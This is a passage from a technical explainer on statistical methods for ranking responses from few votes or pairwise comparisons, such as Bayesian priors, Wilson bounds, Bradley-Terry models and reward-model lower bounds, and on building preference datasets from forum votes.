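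L · ∫₀^X (X − p) f(p) dp + ∫_X^1 (p − X) f(p) dp

To find the best X, consider raising it by a tiny amount. If the true rate is below X, which has probability F(X), the loss grows by L times that amount. If the true rate is above X, the loss shrinks by the amount itself. At the best X the two effects cancel:

L · F(X) = 1 − F(X), so F(X) = 1/(1 + L)

The score is therefore the 1/(1 + L) quantile of the posterior. Miller suggests L = 5, which gives the true rate a one in six chance of falling below the score. With L = 1, the score is the posterior median.

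Miller's formula starts each response with one imaginary favourable vote and one imaginary unfavourable vote. After three favourable votes, response B's posterior is Beta(4, 1), for which F(X) = X⁴. Its score is the X at which F(X) = 1/6, which is the fourth root of 1/6, or 0.639. D scores 0.809, C 0.734, A 0.408 and E 0.167, so the ranking is D, C, B, A, E, the same as under the Wilson lower bound.

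The loss multiple also shows how cautious a given z is. At z = 1.96, the bound nominally has a 2.5% chance of being too high, which corresponds to L = 39. Reddit's later value of 1.28 corresponds to an L of about 9, its original value of 1 to about 5, and the 1.65 in Miller's formula for star ratings to about 19. These conversions are only approximate for the Wilson bound, because it isn't a posterior quantile. Still, most people who copied z = 1.96 probably didn't mean to treat overrating a comment as 39 times as bad as underrating it.

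With the Beta(8, 2) prior, which has a mean of 0.8 and a strength of ten votes, the choice of score alone produces five different orders:

| Response | Votes | Lower sixth (L = 5) | Median (L = 1) | Mean | Upper sixth (L = 1/5) | Chance that p > 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1–0 | 0.711 | 0.838 | 0.818 | 0.926 | 26% |
| B | 3–0 | 0.754 | 0.864 | 0.846 | 0.938 | 34% |
| C | 9–1 | 0.776 | 0.862 | 0.850 | 0.925 | 29% |
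| D | 85–15 | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.845 | 0.879 | 4% |
| E | 0–0 | 0.683 | 0.820 | 0.800 | 0.917 | 23% |
| Order | | D, C, B, A, E | B, C, D, A, E | C, B, D, A, E | B, A, C, E, D | B, C, A, E, D |

D's rank changes the most. With a hundred votes, its rate is unlikely to be very low, so it ranks first on the cautious score, but its rate is also almost certainly not above 90%.

Miller calls the choice of loss function "somewhat arbitrary", and his is limited because it penalizes errors in an item's score as if all its neighbours were in their correct places. In a real list the neighbours' positions are uncertain too, and ranking two responses in the wrong order does little harm if their true rates are nearly equal.

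### When to use the mean

Suppose a team will keep three of the five responses as training examples, and the benefit of each is proportional to the share of people who like it. The expected total benefit is proportional to the sum of the posterior means, so the team should keep the three responses with the highest means, C, B and D. B's true rate may be 95% or 70%, but overestimates and underestimates average out across many such choices. The posterior mean also minimises the expected squared error of each estimate.

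*How to Count Thumb-Ups and Thumb-Downs* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2011) makes a similar argument using the Probability Ranking Principle, under which a search engine orders documents by the probability that each is relevant. For a voted item, the corresponding number is the probability that the next voter will approve, which equals the posterior mean.

Sorting by a lower quantile makes sense when overrating a response does more harm than underrating it. A site that shows only one answer to a medical question may prefer D, whose approval is almost certainly above 75%, to C, whose mean is slightly higher. But uncertainty alone doesn't justify this caution. If leaving out a good example does a team as much harm as including an equally bad one, sorting by a lower quantile only makes the team discard good responses that few people rated.

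For star ratings, *bayesian ranking for rated items* (2017) gives code for another cautious method, which assigns a utility to each rating, adds imaginary ratings as a prior, and sorts by expected utility. In the earlier star example, an item with twelve four-star ratings and one with nine five-star and three one-star ratings had the same estimated average, 3.71. If a one-star experience has a utility of −5 and the other levels keep their usual values of 2 to 5, the first item scores 3.35 and the second 2.29.

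These utilities penalise an item for upsetting people, while a lower quantile penalises it for having few ratings. Thumbs votes have only two outcomes, so any utilities that favour an upvote give the same order as the mean. A team that wants a cautious ranking of thumbs votes therefore needs a lower quantile or something like it.

### Finding the best responses

Sometimes the aim is to find as many of the best responses as possible, for example so that experts can study them. The natural score is then the probability that a response's true rate is above some threshold. Under Beta(8, 2), about 23% of all responses have a true rate above 90%, so E, which has no votes, has a 23% chance of being one of them, while D has only a 4% chance. If the threshold is 80%, which 56% of responses exceed, the order changes to D (90%), C (76%), B (73%), A (62%) and E (56%). The ranking therefore depends on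 the threshold, and so on how long the list will be.

Henderson and Newton (*Making the cut*, 2013) remove that dependence with a score called the r-value. For each possible list length, measured as a share of all items, they find the threshold that the same share of true rates would exceed. They then sort items by the probability that their true rates exceed it. An item's r-value is the smallest share at which it makes the list, so lower is better.

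The five responses illustrate the procedure. For a list of one, the threshold is the rate that 20% of responses exceed, about 0.907, and B has the best chance of exceeding it. For a list of two, the threshold falls to 0.850, and C and B are nearly tied for first. For a list of three, it falls to 0.788, and D comes first, followed by C and B. A first makes the list when it has four places. The r-values are therefore 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C, 0.6 for D, 0.8 for A and 1 for E.

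In the models that Henderson and Newton analyse mathematically, r-values maximise the expected overlap between the reported and true top lists, at every list length. They also fitted a beta-binomial model to 5,719 sets of genes, where each gene's result was a yes or no, like a vote. Compared with the r-values, raw shares ranked small sets too high, and posterior means ranked large sets too high. Shrinkage keeps a small set's posterior mean close to the average, so the set seldom reaches the top even though its true rate might be very high.

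This is a drawback only if overlap is the goal. Choosing by posterior mean gives the highest expected average approval for a list of a given length. The overlap measure scores a response that narrowly missed the true top list the same as a terrible one. Average approval probably matters more for choosing training examples, since a model learns from every example on the list.

If every response has the same number of votes, the choice of what to sort by doesn't matter. *Invidious Comparisons* (Gu and Koenker, 2020) shows that when all measurements are equally precise, the posterior mean and the probability of being among the best give the same ranking. When precision varies, the threshold used to define "best" can make a large difference. In one of the paper's examples, 85% of units have a true value of −1, 10% have 0.5 and 5% have 5, and the task is to find the last group while keeping false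 selections to 10%. Sorting by the probability that a unit's value is above zero found 39% of that group, while sorting by the probability that it is in the top 5% found 69%.

The weaker rule favours precisely measured units that are only slightly good. The equivalent rule for votes would sort by the chance that most people approve. Under a uniform prior, that chance is 99.4% for C and almost 100% for an item with 600 votes for and 400 against, so the item with 60% approval would rank above C.

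Even sorting by the best score produces many mistakes when votes are few. Gu and Koenker consider a case where the true values and the noise are both normally distributed with the same variance. If someone knew both distributions exactly and picked the top 10%, 53% of their picks would still be wrong, though about half of those would miss the cut-off by roughly half a standard deviation or less. When the true values varied five times as much as the noise, only 30% of the picks were wrong.

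In a beta-binomial model, the two variances are equal when the number of votes per response, n, equals the prior strength, m. If the prior strength is ten, then with ten votes per response, roughly half of the responses ranked in the top tenth would not belong there. Reducing that to 30% would take about fifty votes per response. These figures are rough because approval rates don't follow a normal curve.

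Gu and Koenker recommend limiting the expected share of wrong picks and accepting a shorter list. Suppose a team wants responses with true approval above 80% and will accept an expected 20% of its picks being wrong. D has a 10% chance of being a wrong pick, C 24% and B 27%. Picking D and C gives an expected error rate of 17%, but adding B raises it to 20.4%, so the team would pick only D and C.

### Sorting to gather votes

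A live site may want to show uncertain responses near the top so that readers vote on them, as one LessWrong reader suggested for new posts. Sorting by an upper quantile moves such responses up. In the table, the upper sixth puts E, which has no votes, above D, because E might be excellent and D almost certainly isn't. One unfavourable vote would lower E's score from 0.917 to 0.855, below D's.

The drawback is that readers see more bad responses. A commenter on *How not to sort by a complicated frequentist formula* also pointed out that some comments get no votes because nobody finds them interesting. A site that keeps promoting them to learn more about them would waste its readers' attention and collect few votes. Another reply proposed counting how many people had read each comment. The more people read a comment without voting, the less likely it is to be very good, and the less there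 is to gain from showing it again.

A team can use the same method to decide which responses to send out for more ratings, but not to choose the final training examples. Promising responses will then get more votes, so anyone who later fits a prior has to account for vote counts that depend on quality.

### Coverage, axioms and human judgement

The largest body of published evidence on these methods is about coverage, or how often an interval contains the true rate over repeated samples. Most of the published support does not address whether the methods rank items well.

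Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of interval for small benchmarks of language models, where a right or wrong answer is mathematically the same as a vote for or against. They drew 100 true accuracies at random and simulated 200 benchmarks for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions. The standard interval, the Wald interval, uses the normal curve, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. With 100 questions, 95% Wald intervals contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they did worse. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals from a Beta(1, 1) prior came close to their targets at every size.

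In an exact calculation with the same assumptions, the standard interval for three votes contains the true rate only about 50% of the time, compared with about 96% for the Wilson interval. The standard interval misses so often because half of all such samples are unanimous, which gives it zero width.

The main simulation favored the Bayesian intervals, though, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. This guarantees the right coverage on average. The Wilson result is more informative because that method assumes no such distribution. Bowyer and colleagues also drew accuracies from Beta(10, 10), Beta(100, 20) and Beta(20, 100) while keeping the uniform prior. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide for small samples, but the problem faded fairly quickly as the samples grew. Fixed accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95% gave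 similar results.

Bowyer and colleagues ran another simulation in which questions came in related groups, much as votes can influence one another. Wilson intervals, which ignore the groups, no longer had the right coverage. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups had the right coverage at every sample size.

Good coverage is useful for reporting how uncertain an approval rate is, but a method with good coverage can still be useless for ranking. If true rates follow Beta(8, 2), 95% of them fall between 52% and 97%. Giving every response that same interval, whatever its votes, would achieve perfect 95% coverage but leave every response tied. Conversely, when every response has three votes, the raw average ranks them as well as any posterior mean, although its standard interval has very poor coverage.

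Zhang and colleagues instead judge scores by two axioms borrowed from economics, and prove that only Dirichlet prior smoothing and its special cases satisfy both. For thumbs votes, this smoothing is the Bayesian average, (k + a)/(n + a + b). Adding one upvote and one downvote is a special case.

Two familiar economic principles show what such rules can and can't settle. The first is that more of a good thing is worth more, so an extra favourable vote should always raise the score. The raw average breaks this rule because an item with no votes against gets the same score from three favourable votes as from four. The second is that each extra unit adds less than the last. Net votes break this rule because every favourable vote adds the same amount. The Wilson lower bound also breaks it. For an item with ten votes against, the first three favourable votes raise the bound by increasing amounts,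 from 0 to 0.016, 0.047 and then 0.082. The Bayesian average follows both rules.

The principle of shrinking steps is reasonable for an estimate of approval, because each new vote changes an average less, but it is harder to justify for a cautious score. Miller's lower sixth, which is the best possible score for his loss function, also breaks it. For the item with ten votes against, the score rises from 0.016 to 0.062 and then to 0.111, so the second step is larger than the first. Axioms like these also don't determine how strong the prior should be, because the Bayesian average follows both principles for any positive a and b, including all the prior strengths that put the five responses in six different orders.

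Human judgement provides a third kind of evidence. For *How do People Sort by Ratings?* (2019), Talton and colleagues collected 48,000 rankings of pairs of items from 4,000 crowd workers, along with 4,800 written explanations. They studied how people choose between items with different sets of ratings, which comparisons cause the most disagreement, and how the display of ratings affects people's choices. This can help a designer build a list that readers find sensible. But the workers judged only the ratings, so their agreement with a formula doesn't show that the formula ranks the better item first.

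### Hide some votes and predict them

A direct test is to hide some of the votes, score the responses using the rest, and see how well the scores predict the hidden ones. The analyst has to fit the prior on the visible votes only. Otherwise the hidden votes influence the predictions they are supposed to test.

Suppose a response has h hidden votes, of which g are favourable, and a method predicts an approval rate of s. Its log loss is

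−[g · log s + (h − g) · log(1 − s)]

The analyst adds this up over all responses and divides by the number of hidden votes. A lower result is better. Suppose response B had ten hidden votes, eight of them favourable. Adding one imaginary vote each way would give a prediction of 0.80 and a loss of 0.50 per vote. The Beta(8, 2) prior would give a prediction of 0.846 and a loss of 0.51. The raw average would give a prediction of 1.00, and the two unfavourable votes would make its loss infinite.

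Log loss is a fair test only for scores meant to predict votes. The Wilson lower bound for B is deliberately low, at 0.438, and would have a loss of 0.77. Cautious scores like this should instead be judged by the quality of the lists they produce, which can be measured by taking the top responses under each score and comparing the average approval among their hidden votes.

The length of that list matters. Take a pool in which true rates follow Beta(8, 2), half the responses have three visible votes, and the other half have twenty. On average, the hidden votes would show these approval rates:

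| Sorting score | Top 10% of responses | Top 40% of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 85.8% | 86.6% |
| Wilson lower bound, z = 1.96 | 91.5% | 83.9% |
| Posterior mean | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| Lower sixth of the posterior | 91.5% | 86.6% |
| Random choice | 80.0% | 80.0% |

For the short list, all three corrections choose responses with 19 or 20 favourable votes out of 20, while the raw average mostly chooses ones with three out of three. For the long list, the Wilson bound does worse than the raw average because it ranks responses with 14 favourable votes out of 20 (73% expected approval) above those with three out of three (85%). A team that tested only the top 10% would see no difference between the corrections, and might lose three points by using the Wilson bound to select 40% of its data.

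One hidden vote per response is enough for this comparison, because the hidden votes played no part in choosing the lists. Only responses that appear on one list but not the other affect the result. If each list has 200 such responses and approval is around 80%, the difference in approval between those two groups has a standard error of about four percentage points. Repeating the test with different random splits makes the result depend less on which votes the analyst hid.

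Checking how well each list matches the top responses by hidden average is a poor test when there are few hidden votes, because luck again puts some responses at the top.

Squared error has a similar problem, since luck in the hidden votes adds to every method's error. Brown removed it in his baseball test by subtracting the error that someone who knew each player's true ability would still have made. For votes, if q is the hidden share of favourable votes on a response, the amount to subtract is

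q(1 − q)/(h − 1)

This requires at least two hidden votes. Brown divided by h instead, which makes little difference with his minimum of 11 at-bats. The subtraction shows how large the improvement is, but doesn't change which method does best. Without the subtraction, a method that halved the real error might seem to help only slightly.

The number of visible votes per response should match the number in the data that the team will rank, because a correction that works best with twenty visible votes may not work best with three. Brown's best method changed with the amount of data. With only the first month of the season's data, the best prediction for a player was the average of that player's group (pitchers or non-pitchers). After five months, a non-pitcher's own average did almost as well as the group's, and some shrinkage methods did noticeably better than either.

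Hiding all but three votes on responses with many votes gives a precise answer key, but these responses may differ from the ones that only three people rated. If the budget allows, buying extra votes for a random sample of the responses with few votes is better.

Henderson and Newton ran a similar test on basketball free throws. In the 2013–14 season, 461 professional players attempted at least one, and 13 had perfect records, with a median of only four attempts. ESPN ranked only players who had made at least 125, which excluded Ray Allen, who made 105 out of 116. Henderson and Newton ranked the players on results through December, then compared the top of each ranking with estimates of true ability based on the whole season. The r-values matched these estimates better than raw averages or posterior means did. Brian Roberts, who had made all 18 of his attempts, ranked second by r-value and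 twelfth by posterior mean. He finished the season with the best record among players who met ESPN's minimum.

The test was flawed because the full season included the months used to produce the rankings. A player who was lucky before January would also look better in the full-season results, which favours methods that shrink less. The test also measured overlap, which r-values are designed to maximise. In simulations, Henderson and Newton found that the advantage of r-values was smaller when the true values included more extreme cases than the fitted normal curve allowed.

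*Star Quality* (McGlohon, Glance and Reiter, 2010) came closer to the problem of sorting rated items. It used 8 million product reviews and 1.5 million merchant reviews to compare ways of estimating quality, judging them by how well they ranked pairs of products or merchants. In a repeat of the comparison with Netflix film ratings, the methods performed surprisingly alike, probably because most of the films had many ratings and so needed little correction.

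A hidden-vote test measures how well a method handles random variation in the votes, but it can't detect a bias that the hidden and visible votes share. If early votes swayed later ones, or satisfied users rarely voted, a method could predict the hidden votes well and still be wrong about everyone else. Hiding all the votes of some users, instead of random votes, checks whether the scores hold for other voters on the same site, but not whether they hold for people who don't vote.

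## Score responses from few head-to-head comparisons

The strength of evidence from a head-to-head win depends on the opponent. Suppose people prefer a strong response to an average one 73% of the time, and a weak response to an average one 27% of the time. An average response would then usually beat the weak one and lose to the strong one, so a win over the weak one is little evidence of quality, while a win over the strong one is much better evidence. A Wilson lower bound or Bayesian average calculated from win and loss counts would treat the two wins alike.

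This matters when items meet in many different pairings, as language models do on Arena, or when a prompt has several responses. If a prompt has only two responses, each has just one opponent, so the earlier methods can estimate the share of people who prefer the first. But a reward model works with scores, so a team still has to decide how large a score difference one or two votes justify.

### Why a perfect record gets an infinite score

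The Bradley-Terry model allows for opponents by giving each item i a score, sᵢ. Let w_ij be the number of times that item i beat item j. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of all the results together is

P(results) = product over all i and j of σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)^(w_ij)

Only differences between scores matter, so analysts often set the average score to zero. Maximum likelihood picks the scores that make this probability as large as possible. Setting its derivative with respect to sᵢ to zero gives

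wins of i = sum over opponents j of n_ij · σ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

where n_ij is the number of times i and j met. Each item's actual wins must equal the number that the model expects. But σ is below 1 for any finite difference, so the expected wins of an item that has never lost are always too low. Raising its score always improves the fit, and the estimate is infinite. As *Ranking with multiple types of pairwise comparisons* (2022) points out, this makes it impossible to tell two undefeated items apart, even if one has a single win and the other has fifty.

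Maximum likelihood can give infinite scores even when no response has a perfect record. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, explain that it gives finite scores only if a chain of wins leads from every item to every other. If one group of responses has won every comparison against another group, the estimated gap between the groups is infinite. A pair with one vote can't meet the condition on its own.

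### Priors on the score difference

A prior fixes this by making very large differences implausible. Let d be the difference between two scores, and give it a normal prior with mean 0 and variance v. After one win, the most probable difference is the one that maximises

log σ(d) − d²/(2v)

Setting the derivative to zero gives

1 − σ(d) = d/v

With v = 1, the solution is about 0.40, which means a 60% chance of winning again. With v = 4, it is about 1.04, or 74%. Here are the results for the vote counts of the running example, read as votes for one response over another:

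| Votes | Maximum likelihood | Prior variance 1 | Prior variance 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–0 | infinite (100%) | 0.40 (60%) | 1.04 (74%) |
| 3–0 | infinite (100%) | 0.88 (71%) | 1.76 (85%) |
| 9–1 | 2.20 (90%) | 1.24 (78%) | 1.78 (86%) |
| 85–15 | 1.73 (85%) | 1.61 (83%) | 1.70 (85%) |

Setting the variance to 1 means assuming that in half of all pairs, at most 66% of people prefer the better response. With a variance of 4, that figure is 79%.

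Calculating σ(d) from only the most probable difference gives a slightly high estimate of the chance of another win. Averaging σ(d) over the posterior gives 59% instead of 60% for the narrower prior, and 70% instead of 74% for the wider one. The gap is largest when votes are few, so the average is the better choice for anyone who needs a probability and not just a ranking.

Minimising −log σ(d) + d²/(2v) gives the same answer as maximising the expression above, so a squared (L2) penalty on scores is equivalent to a normal prior. If the loss is the sum of −log σ over all comparisons plus λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores, each score has a prior variance of 1/λ, and the difference between two scores has a prior variance of 2/λ. Setting λ to 2 gives the narrower prior in the table, and 0.5 gives the wider one. If the code averages the −log σ terms over N comparisons instead of summing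 them, λ has to be divided by N.

In a reward model, an L2 penalty usually applies to the model's weights rather than to the scores directly, which gives the scores a different prior. If the score is a weighted sum of a response's features, the prior variance of the difference between two responses' scores is the squared distance between their features, divided by λ. All pairs share the same weights, so the penalty matters less as the dataset grows, even if each pair still has only one vote.

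A prior can be centred on weights other than zero. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) combine an L2 penalty with a second penalty that pulls the weights toward preferences people have confirmed in words. They tested the method on moral dilemmas with 450 people and on films with 449. Restricting the model to a few meaningful features, such as a film's emotional depth, improved its predictions of held-out choices, and people's corrections could improve them further.

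The main alternative to the normal prior is the logistic prior, which makes every probability of beating an average item equally plausible. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley (2025), in *Learning when to rank*, show that it has the same effect as giving every item one imaginary win and one imaginary loss against an average opponent. Whelan (2017), in *Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons*, compares several families of priors for rating sports teams. He wants a prior that treats all teams alike, treats wins and losses symmetrically, has a finite total probability, and stays the same for the remaining teams when one is removed. Independent normal or logistic priors on the scores meet all four requirements. Jerdee and Newman find that the choice between the two makes little difference in practice.

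### How much the prior helps

The width of the prior matters more than its shape, and Jerdee and Newman estimated the width from data. Their "depth of competition" is the typical difference between two randomly chosen competitors, on the same scale as d. It was 0.68 for Scrabble players, 1.01 for professional basketball teams and 1.73 for national football teams, so a variance of 1 is about right for basketball. It was 4.25 for departments that hire each other's computer science graduates, and 26 for captive mice. No single width would suit all of these, so a team collecting feedback would have to estimate the width for its own responses. Isolated pairs with one vote each can't be used for this, just as single votes can't be used to fit the strength of a beta prior.

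Jerdee and Newman tested the models' predictions on 15 datasets by repeatedly hiding 20% of the results. Maximum likelihood gave markedly worse probabilities than the same model with a logistic prior. The best predictions on every dataset, allowing for statistical uncertainty, came from a model that estimated both the width of the prior and the share of contests decided by pure luck. The models differed less in how often they picked the right winner. A prior may therefore matter more for setting training probabilities than for deciding which response is better.

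Even with a prior, the ordinary model gives every item its own rank, however little evidence separates them. Morel-Balbi and Kirkley's method allows ties and assigns different ranks only when the results justify them. In a simulation of 50 players at three levels of skill, their method put everyone in one rank when there were few matches, while the ordinary model produced a complete order. In another simulation, where all 150 players had different skills, their method still described the results better when there were few matches, but the ordinary model did better once there were enough. A tie could be a reason to leave a pair of responses out of training data.

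### The wiki-survey rule

A much simpler rule ignores opponents altogether. Salganik and Levy (2012), in *Wiki surveys*, describe a website, All Our Ideas, where people choose between two ideas at a time and can add their own. The site scores each idea by

100 · (wins + 1) / (wins + losses + 2)

This rule is the Bayesian average with one imaginary win and one imaginary loss, so a new idea starts at 50. It's also exactly what the Bradley-Terry model with a logistic prior would give if every opponent were average. If a new response has won once, the rule gives it a 67% chance of beating an average response. The full model gives 74% if the win was over the strong response from the start of this section, and 60% if it was over the weak one.

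Salganik and Levy note that the rule ignores the strength of the opponents and who voted, so a person who votes 100 times has 100 times the influence of a person who votes once. Their fuller model estimates how much each voter values each idea, using other voters' opinions to fill in missing ones. It took about 36 hours to run, too slow for a site that updates its scores live. In two surveys, one for New York City and one for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, the simple scores correlated at about 0.95 with the fuller model's scores.

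That is good evidence for the rule when votes are plentiful, but it doesn't cover sparse feedback. The New York analysis used 26,604 votes on 269 ideas, so each idea appeared in about 200 comparisons on average. The site chose pairs at random, favouring those with fewer votes, which gave most ideas a similar mix of opponents. With two or three comparisons, an idea could easily meet only strong opponents or only weak ones. Salganik and Levy also left out ideas with no wins or no losses, the ones a prior affects most.

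### Empirical Bayes for comparisons

Ragain and colleagues adapted the James–Stein method to comparisons. They first estimate each item's strength, e^s, by maximum likelihood, then pull all the strengths toward equality, moving uncertain ones further. But the uncertainty depends on which two items are compared. NFL teams play mostly within their own conference, so a season's results may be enough to rank two teams in one conference well but not to compare either with a team in the other. The method therefore replaces the single shrinkage weight with a matrix that describes how the errors in different teams' estimated strengths are related.

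Ragain and colleagues tested shrinkage by simulating the 256 games between 32 teams on the real 2016 NFL schedule. They invented the teams' strengths so that they knew the correct answers. Over 1,000 simulations, shrinkage reduced the squared error in the estimated strengths by 51% on average, but the error in the estimated chances of winning by only 12%.

They then used half of a real season to predict teams' win rates in the other half. The best version reduced squared error by 16.8% for the NFL and 9.1% for professional basketball, where teams play 82 games instead of 16. For predictions of individual games, the reductions were 9.2% for the NFL and less than 1% for basketball. In baseball, they trained on 5% of the contests between batters and pitchers and reduced the error in players' predicted success rates by 13.8% to 17.2%. They also drew samples from a wiki survey in which Washington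 Post readers had made 143,704 choices between political figures. Shrinkage greatly improved predictions of individual choices when the sample was small.

The method of measuring uncertainty made a large difference. One version resampled the real results of each pair of teams. Most NFL opponents meet only once in a season, so resampling their single game always gives the same winner and makes the result look certain. That version reduced the NFL error by only 0.9%. The better versions simulated new results from the fitted model. Resampling preference pairs that have one vote each causes the same problem.

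These experiments compared shrinkage only with maximum likelihood, so they don't show whether the matrix does better than a simple L2 penalty. The method also needs finite starting scores, so Ragain and colleagues had to remove every player in the baseball data who had won or lost every contest. This excluded about 41% of the batters but only 1.6% of the contests. In sparse preference data, so many responses win or lose every comparison that this step could remove most of them, though a prior on the scores can make removal unnecessary.

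### Lower bounds for learned rewards

Reinforcement learning searches for responses with the highest reward, so it tends to find the ones that the reward model overrates. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, argue that a model should therefore train against a lower confidence bound on the reward. Their method, pessimistic maximum likelihood, has three steps:

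1. Fit the reward model by maximum likelihood.
2. Find all the reward models that remain plausible given the comparisons.
3. Choose the policy, meaning the way of picking responses, whose average reward is highest under the plausible reward model least favourable to it.

Responses unlike those in the data get a large deduction, because plausible reward models disagree about them.

Zhu and colleagues prove that choosing by the lower bound instead of by maximum likelihood can matter however much data there is. In a problem they construct with four possible responses, choosing by maximum likelihood loses at least 0.1 of reward on average for any number of comparisons, n. With the lower bound, the loss very probably shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the reward is a bounded, weighted sum of known features and that the comparisons cover the best responses well.

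Their follow-up, *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024), gives a simpler example of the danger. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and responses 2 and 3 have rewards of 0. The data compare responses 1 and 2 a thousand times, but responses 1 and 3 only once. Response 3 has a 0.27 probability of winning that one comparison. If it does, maximum likelihood places it infinitely far above response 1, and training settles on the wrong response.

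A normal prior with variance 0.5 on each score also keeps response 1 first in this example. If the thousand votes split as expected and response 3 gets its lucky win, the most probable scores are about 0.37 for response 1 and 0.26 for response 3. The proof compares the lower bound only with maximum likelihood, not with shrinkage. If the prior is right, choosing the response with the highest posterior mean already gives the best expected reward. The lower bound is more useful when nobody trusts the prior, since its guarantee doesn't depend on one.

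The pessimistic method is hard to use with real reward models. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that it may not work directly with neural networks, because the range of plausible models is difficult to calculate. They suggest that the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model has a similar effect, since it keeps the language model near responses that the data cover. Unlimited scores, including DPO's margins, are another obstacle, because subtracting a finite amount from an infinite score leaves it infinite. In a 2024 test with 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, the pessimistic method still led training to the wrong options, and Zhu and colleagues suspect that unlimited rewards caused this.

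Their alternative, iterative data smoothing, changes the labels during training. After each pass through the data, it moves every label part of the way toward the model's own prediction:

new label = (1 − β) · old label + β · σ(reward margin)

Rarely compared pairs change the model slowly, so their labels drift toward one half before their scores have moved far. Frequently compared pairs reach roughly the right margin before their labels drift that far. The timing matters because with unlimited training every label would end at one half and every margin at zero.

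In the small test, smoothing found the best option where the other methods failed, but Zhu and colleagues ran the test with only one random seed. They also trained reward models with 125 million to 3 billion parameters on labels from a larger reward model, which stood in for human judgement. With ordinary training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, and the language model's true reward eventually fell, whereas it kept rising with smoothing. This comparison didn't include the pessimistic method.

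The same paper helps explain why many teams train reward models for only one pass over the data. If all scores start equal, a single training step over the whole dataset moves each response's score in proportion to its wins minus its losses. Stopping early therefore works like a very strong prior, because a response with one win and no losses can gain only a little.

According to *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), researchers still frequently report that training exploits errors in the reward, and several groups have tried using more than one reward model. Taking the lowest of their scores gives a rough lower bound without the calculations that Zhu and colleagues found impractical. But if all the reward models learn from the same misleading vote, they may all score a response too high.

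## Turn forum votes into preference pairs

Forum users vote on answers one at a time, but reward models and DPO train on pairs. To use forum votes, a team therefore has to pair answers to the same question and decide how large a lead makes one the winner. The usual rules are based on the difference or ratio between the two vote totals and take little account of how many votes were cast.

### A logarithmic score

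Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used forum votes as a first stage of training for preference models, before a second stage on more specific tasks. They scored each Stack Exchange answer as

score = log₂(1 + votes), rounded to the nearest whole number

and added one point if the person who asked the question had accepted the answer. Answers with negative votes got −1, so "votes" here must mean upvotes minus downvotes. From each question they sampled two answers with different scores, skipping questions that had no such pair. That gave 5.8 million training pairs.

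Rounding sorts answers into groups, and two answers in the same group count as tied:

| Net votes | below 0 | 0 | 1 | 2–4 | 5–10 | 11–21 | 22–44 | 45–89 | 90–180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

Acceptance moves an answer up one group, about as much as doubling its votes would. For *WorldPM*, Wang and colleagues instead counted acceptance as one extra vote, which matters for an answer with two votes but hardly at all for one with forty.

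A small change in the rule can change where an unrated answer ranks. *WorldPM*'s predecessor places it between disliked answers and answers with one vote. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) gives −1 to answers with zero or negative votes. Under that rule, Response E in the running example, which nobody voted on, would tie with disliked answers and lose to all others.

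For Reddit, Askell and colleagues chose the comment with more votes, even if it led by only one, without any rounding. They also simplified their ranked pairs by labeling one answer good and the other bad. Training on these labels transferred better to later tasks in most of their experiments.

Filtering can leave very little data when the source is narrow. In *Reinforcement learning for question answering in programming domain using public community scoring*, Gorbatovski and Kovalchuk (2024) applied a similar logarithmic score to Stack Overflow questions about Python, leaving out posts with code, links or images. They found 3,076 questions with more than one answer but got only 1,804 pairs from them, so they added thousands of machine-written answers as bad examples. The resulting reward model was right on 95% of validation pairs, though this may be mostly because the machine-written answers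 were easy to spot. When they used it to train a language model, the model began to repeat words and write incoherent sentences. A reward model trained to predict normalised vote totals worked better. This is weak evidence against training on pairs, because the language model had only 125 million parameters.

### The Stanford data

Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) from 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. It has 385,000 pairs of comments. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and a pair enters the dataset only if

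- the post has a score of at least 10,
- both comments have a score of at least 2, and
- the comment with the higher score appeared later.

The last rule keeps early comments from winning just because they were visible for longer. One line of the documentation states the rule backwards, but the introduction and the data fields show that the winner is the later comment.

Each pair also has a score ratio, the winner's score divided by the loser's. The Stanford team suggests that training only on pairs with a large ratio, such as 2 or more, may work better than using all of them. They also suggest limiting the number of pairs from each post and training for fewer passes, because the same comment appears in many pairs and a model can easily overfit. On the cooking forum, they trained a model on pairs with a ratio of at least 2 and no more than five pairs per post. Its accuracy improved on test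 pairs with ratios below 3.5, and they saw no real downside. The experiment changed both the minimum ratio and the number of pairs per post, so the improvement may have come from the limit per post.

Others have adopted both limits. In *shp*, transZ posted code to recreate the version of the data used by RLHFlow, an open-source project for training with human feedback. The code keeps only pairs with a ratio above 2, and at most five per post, which leaves 5,152 of the 18,409 pairs in Stanford's test set, or 28%.

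A larger successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds Stack Exchange and has between one million and ten million pairs. It leaves out Stack Exchange answers with a score of zero, so nobody has to guess whether an unrated answer is bad.

### All or nothing

Newer forum datasets use stricter thresholds. Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built *LitBench* from stories on r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs with a vote gap of less than 25% of the winner's votes. Like Stanford, they required the winner to have been posted later than the loser. The training set has 43,827 pairs. *EnGRICH* (2026), a paper on reward models, both trains and tests on LitBench.

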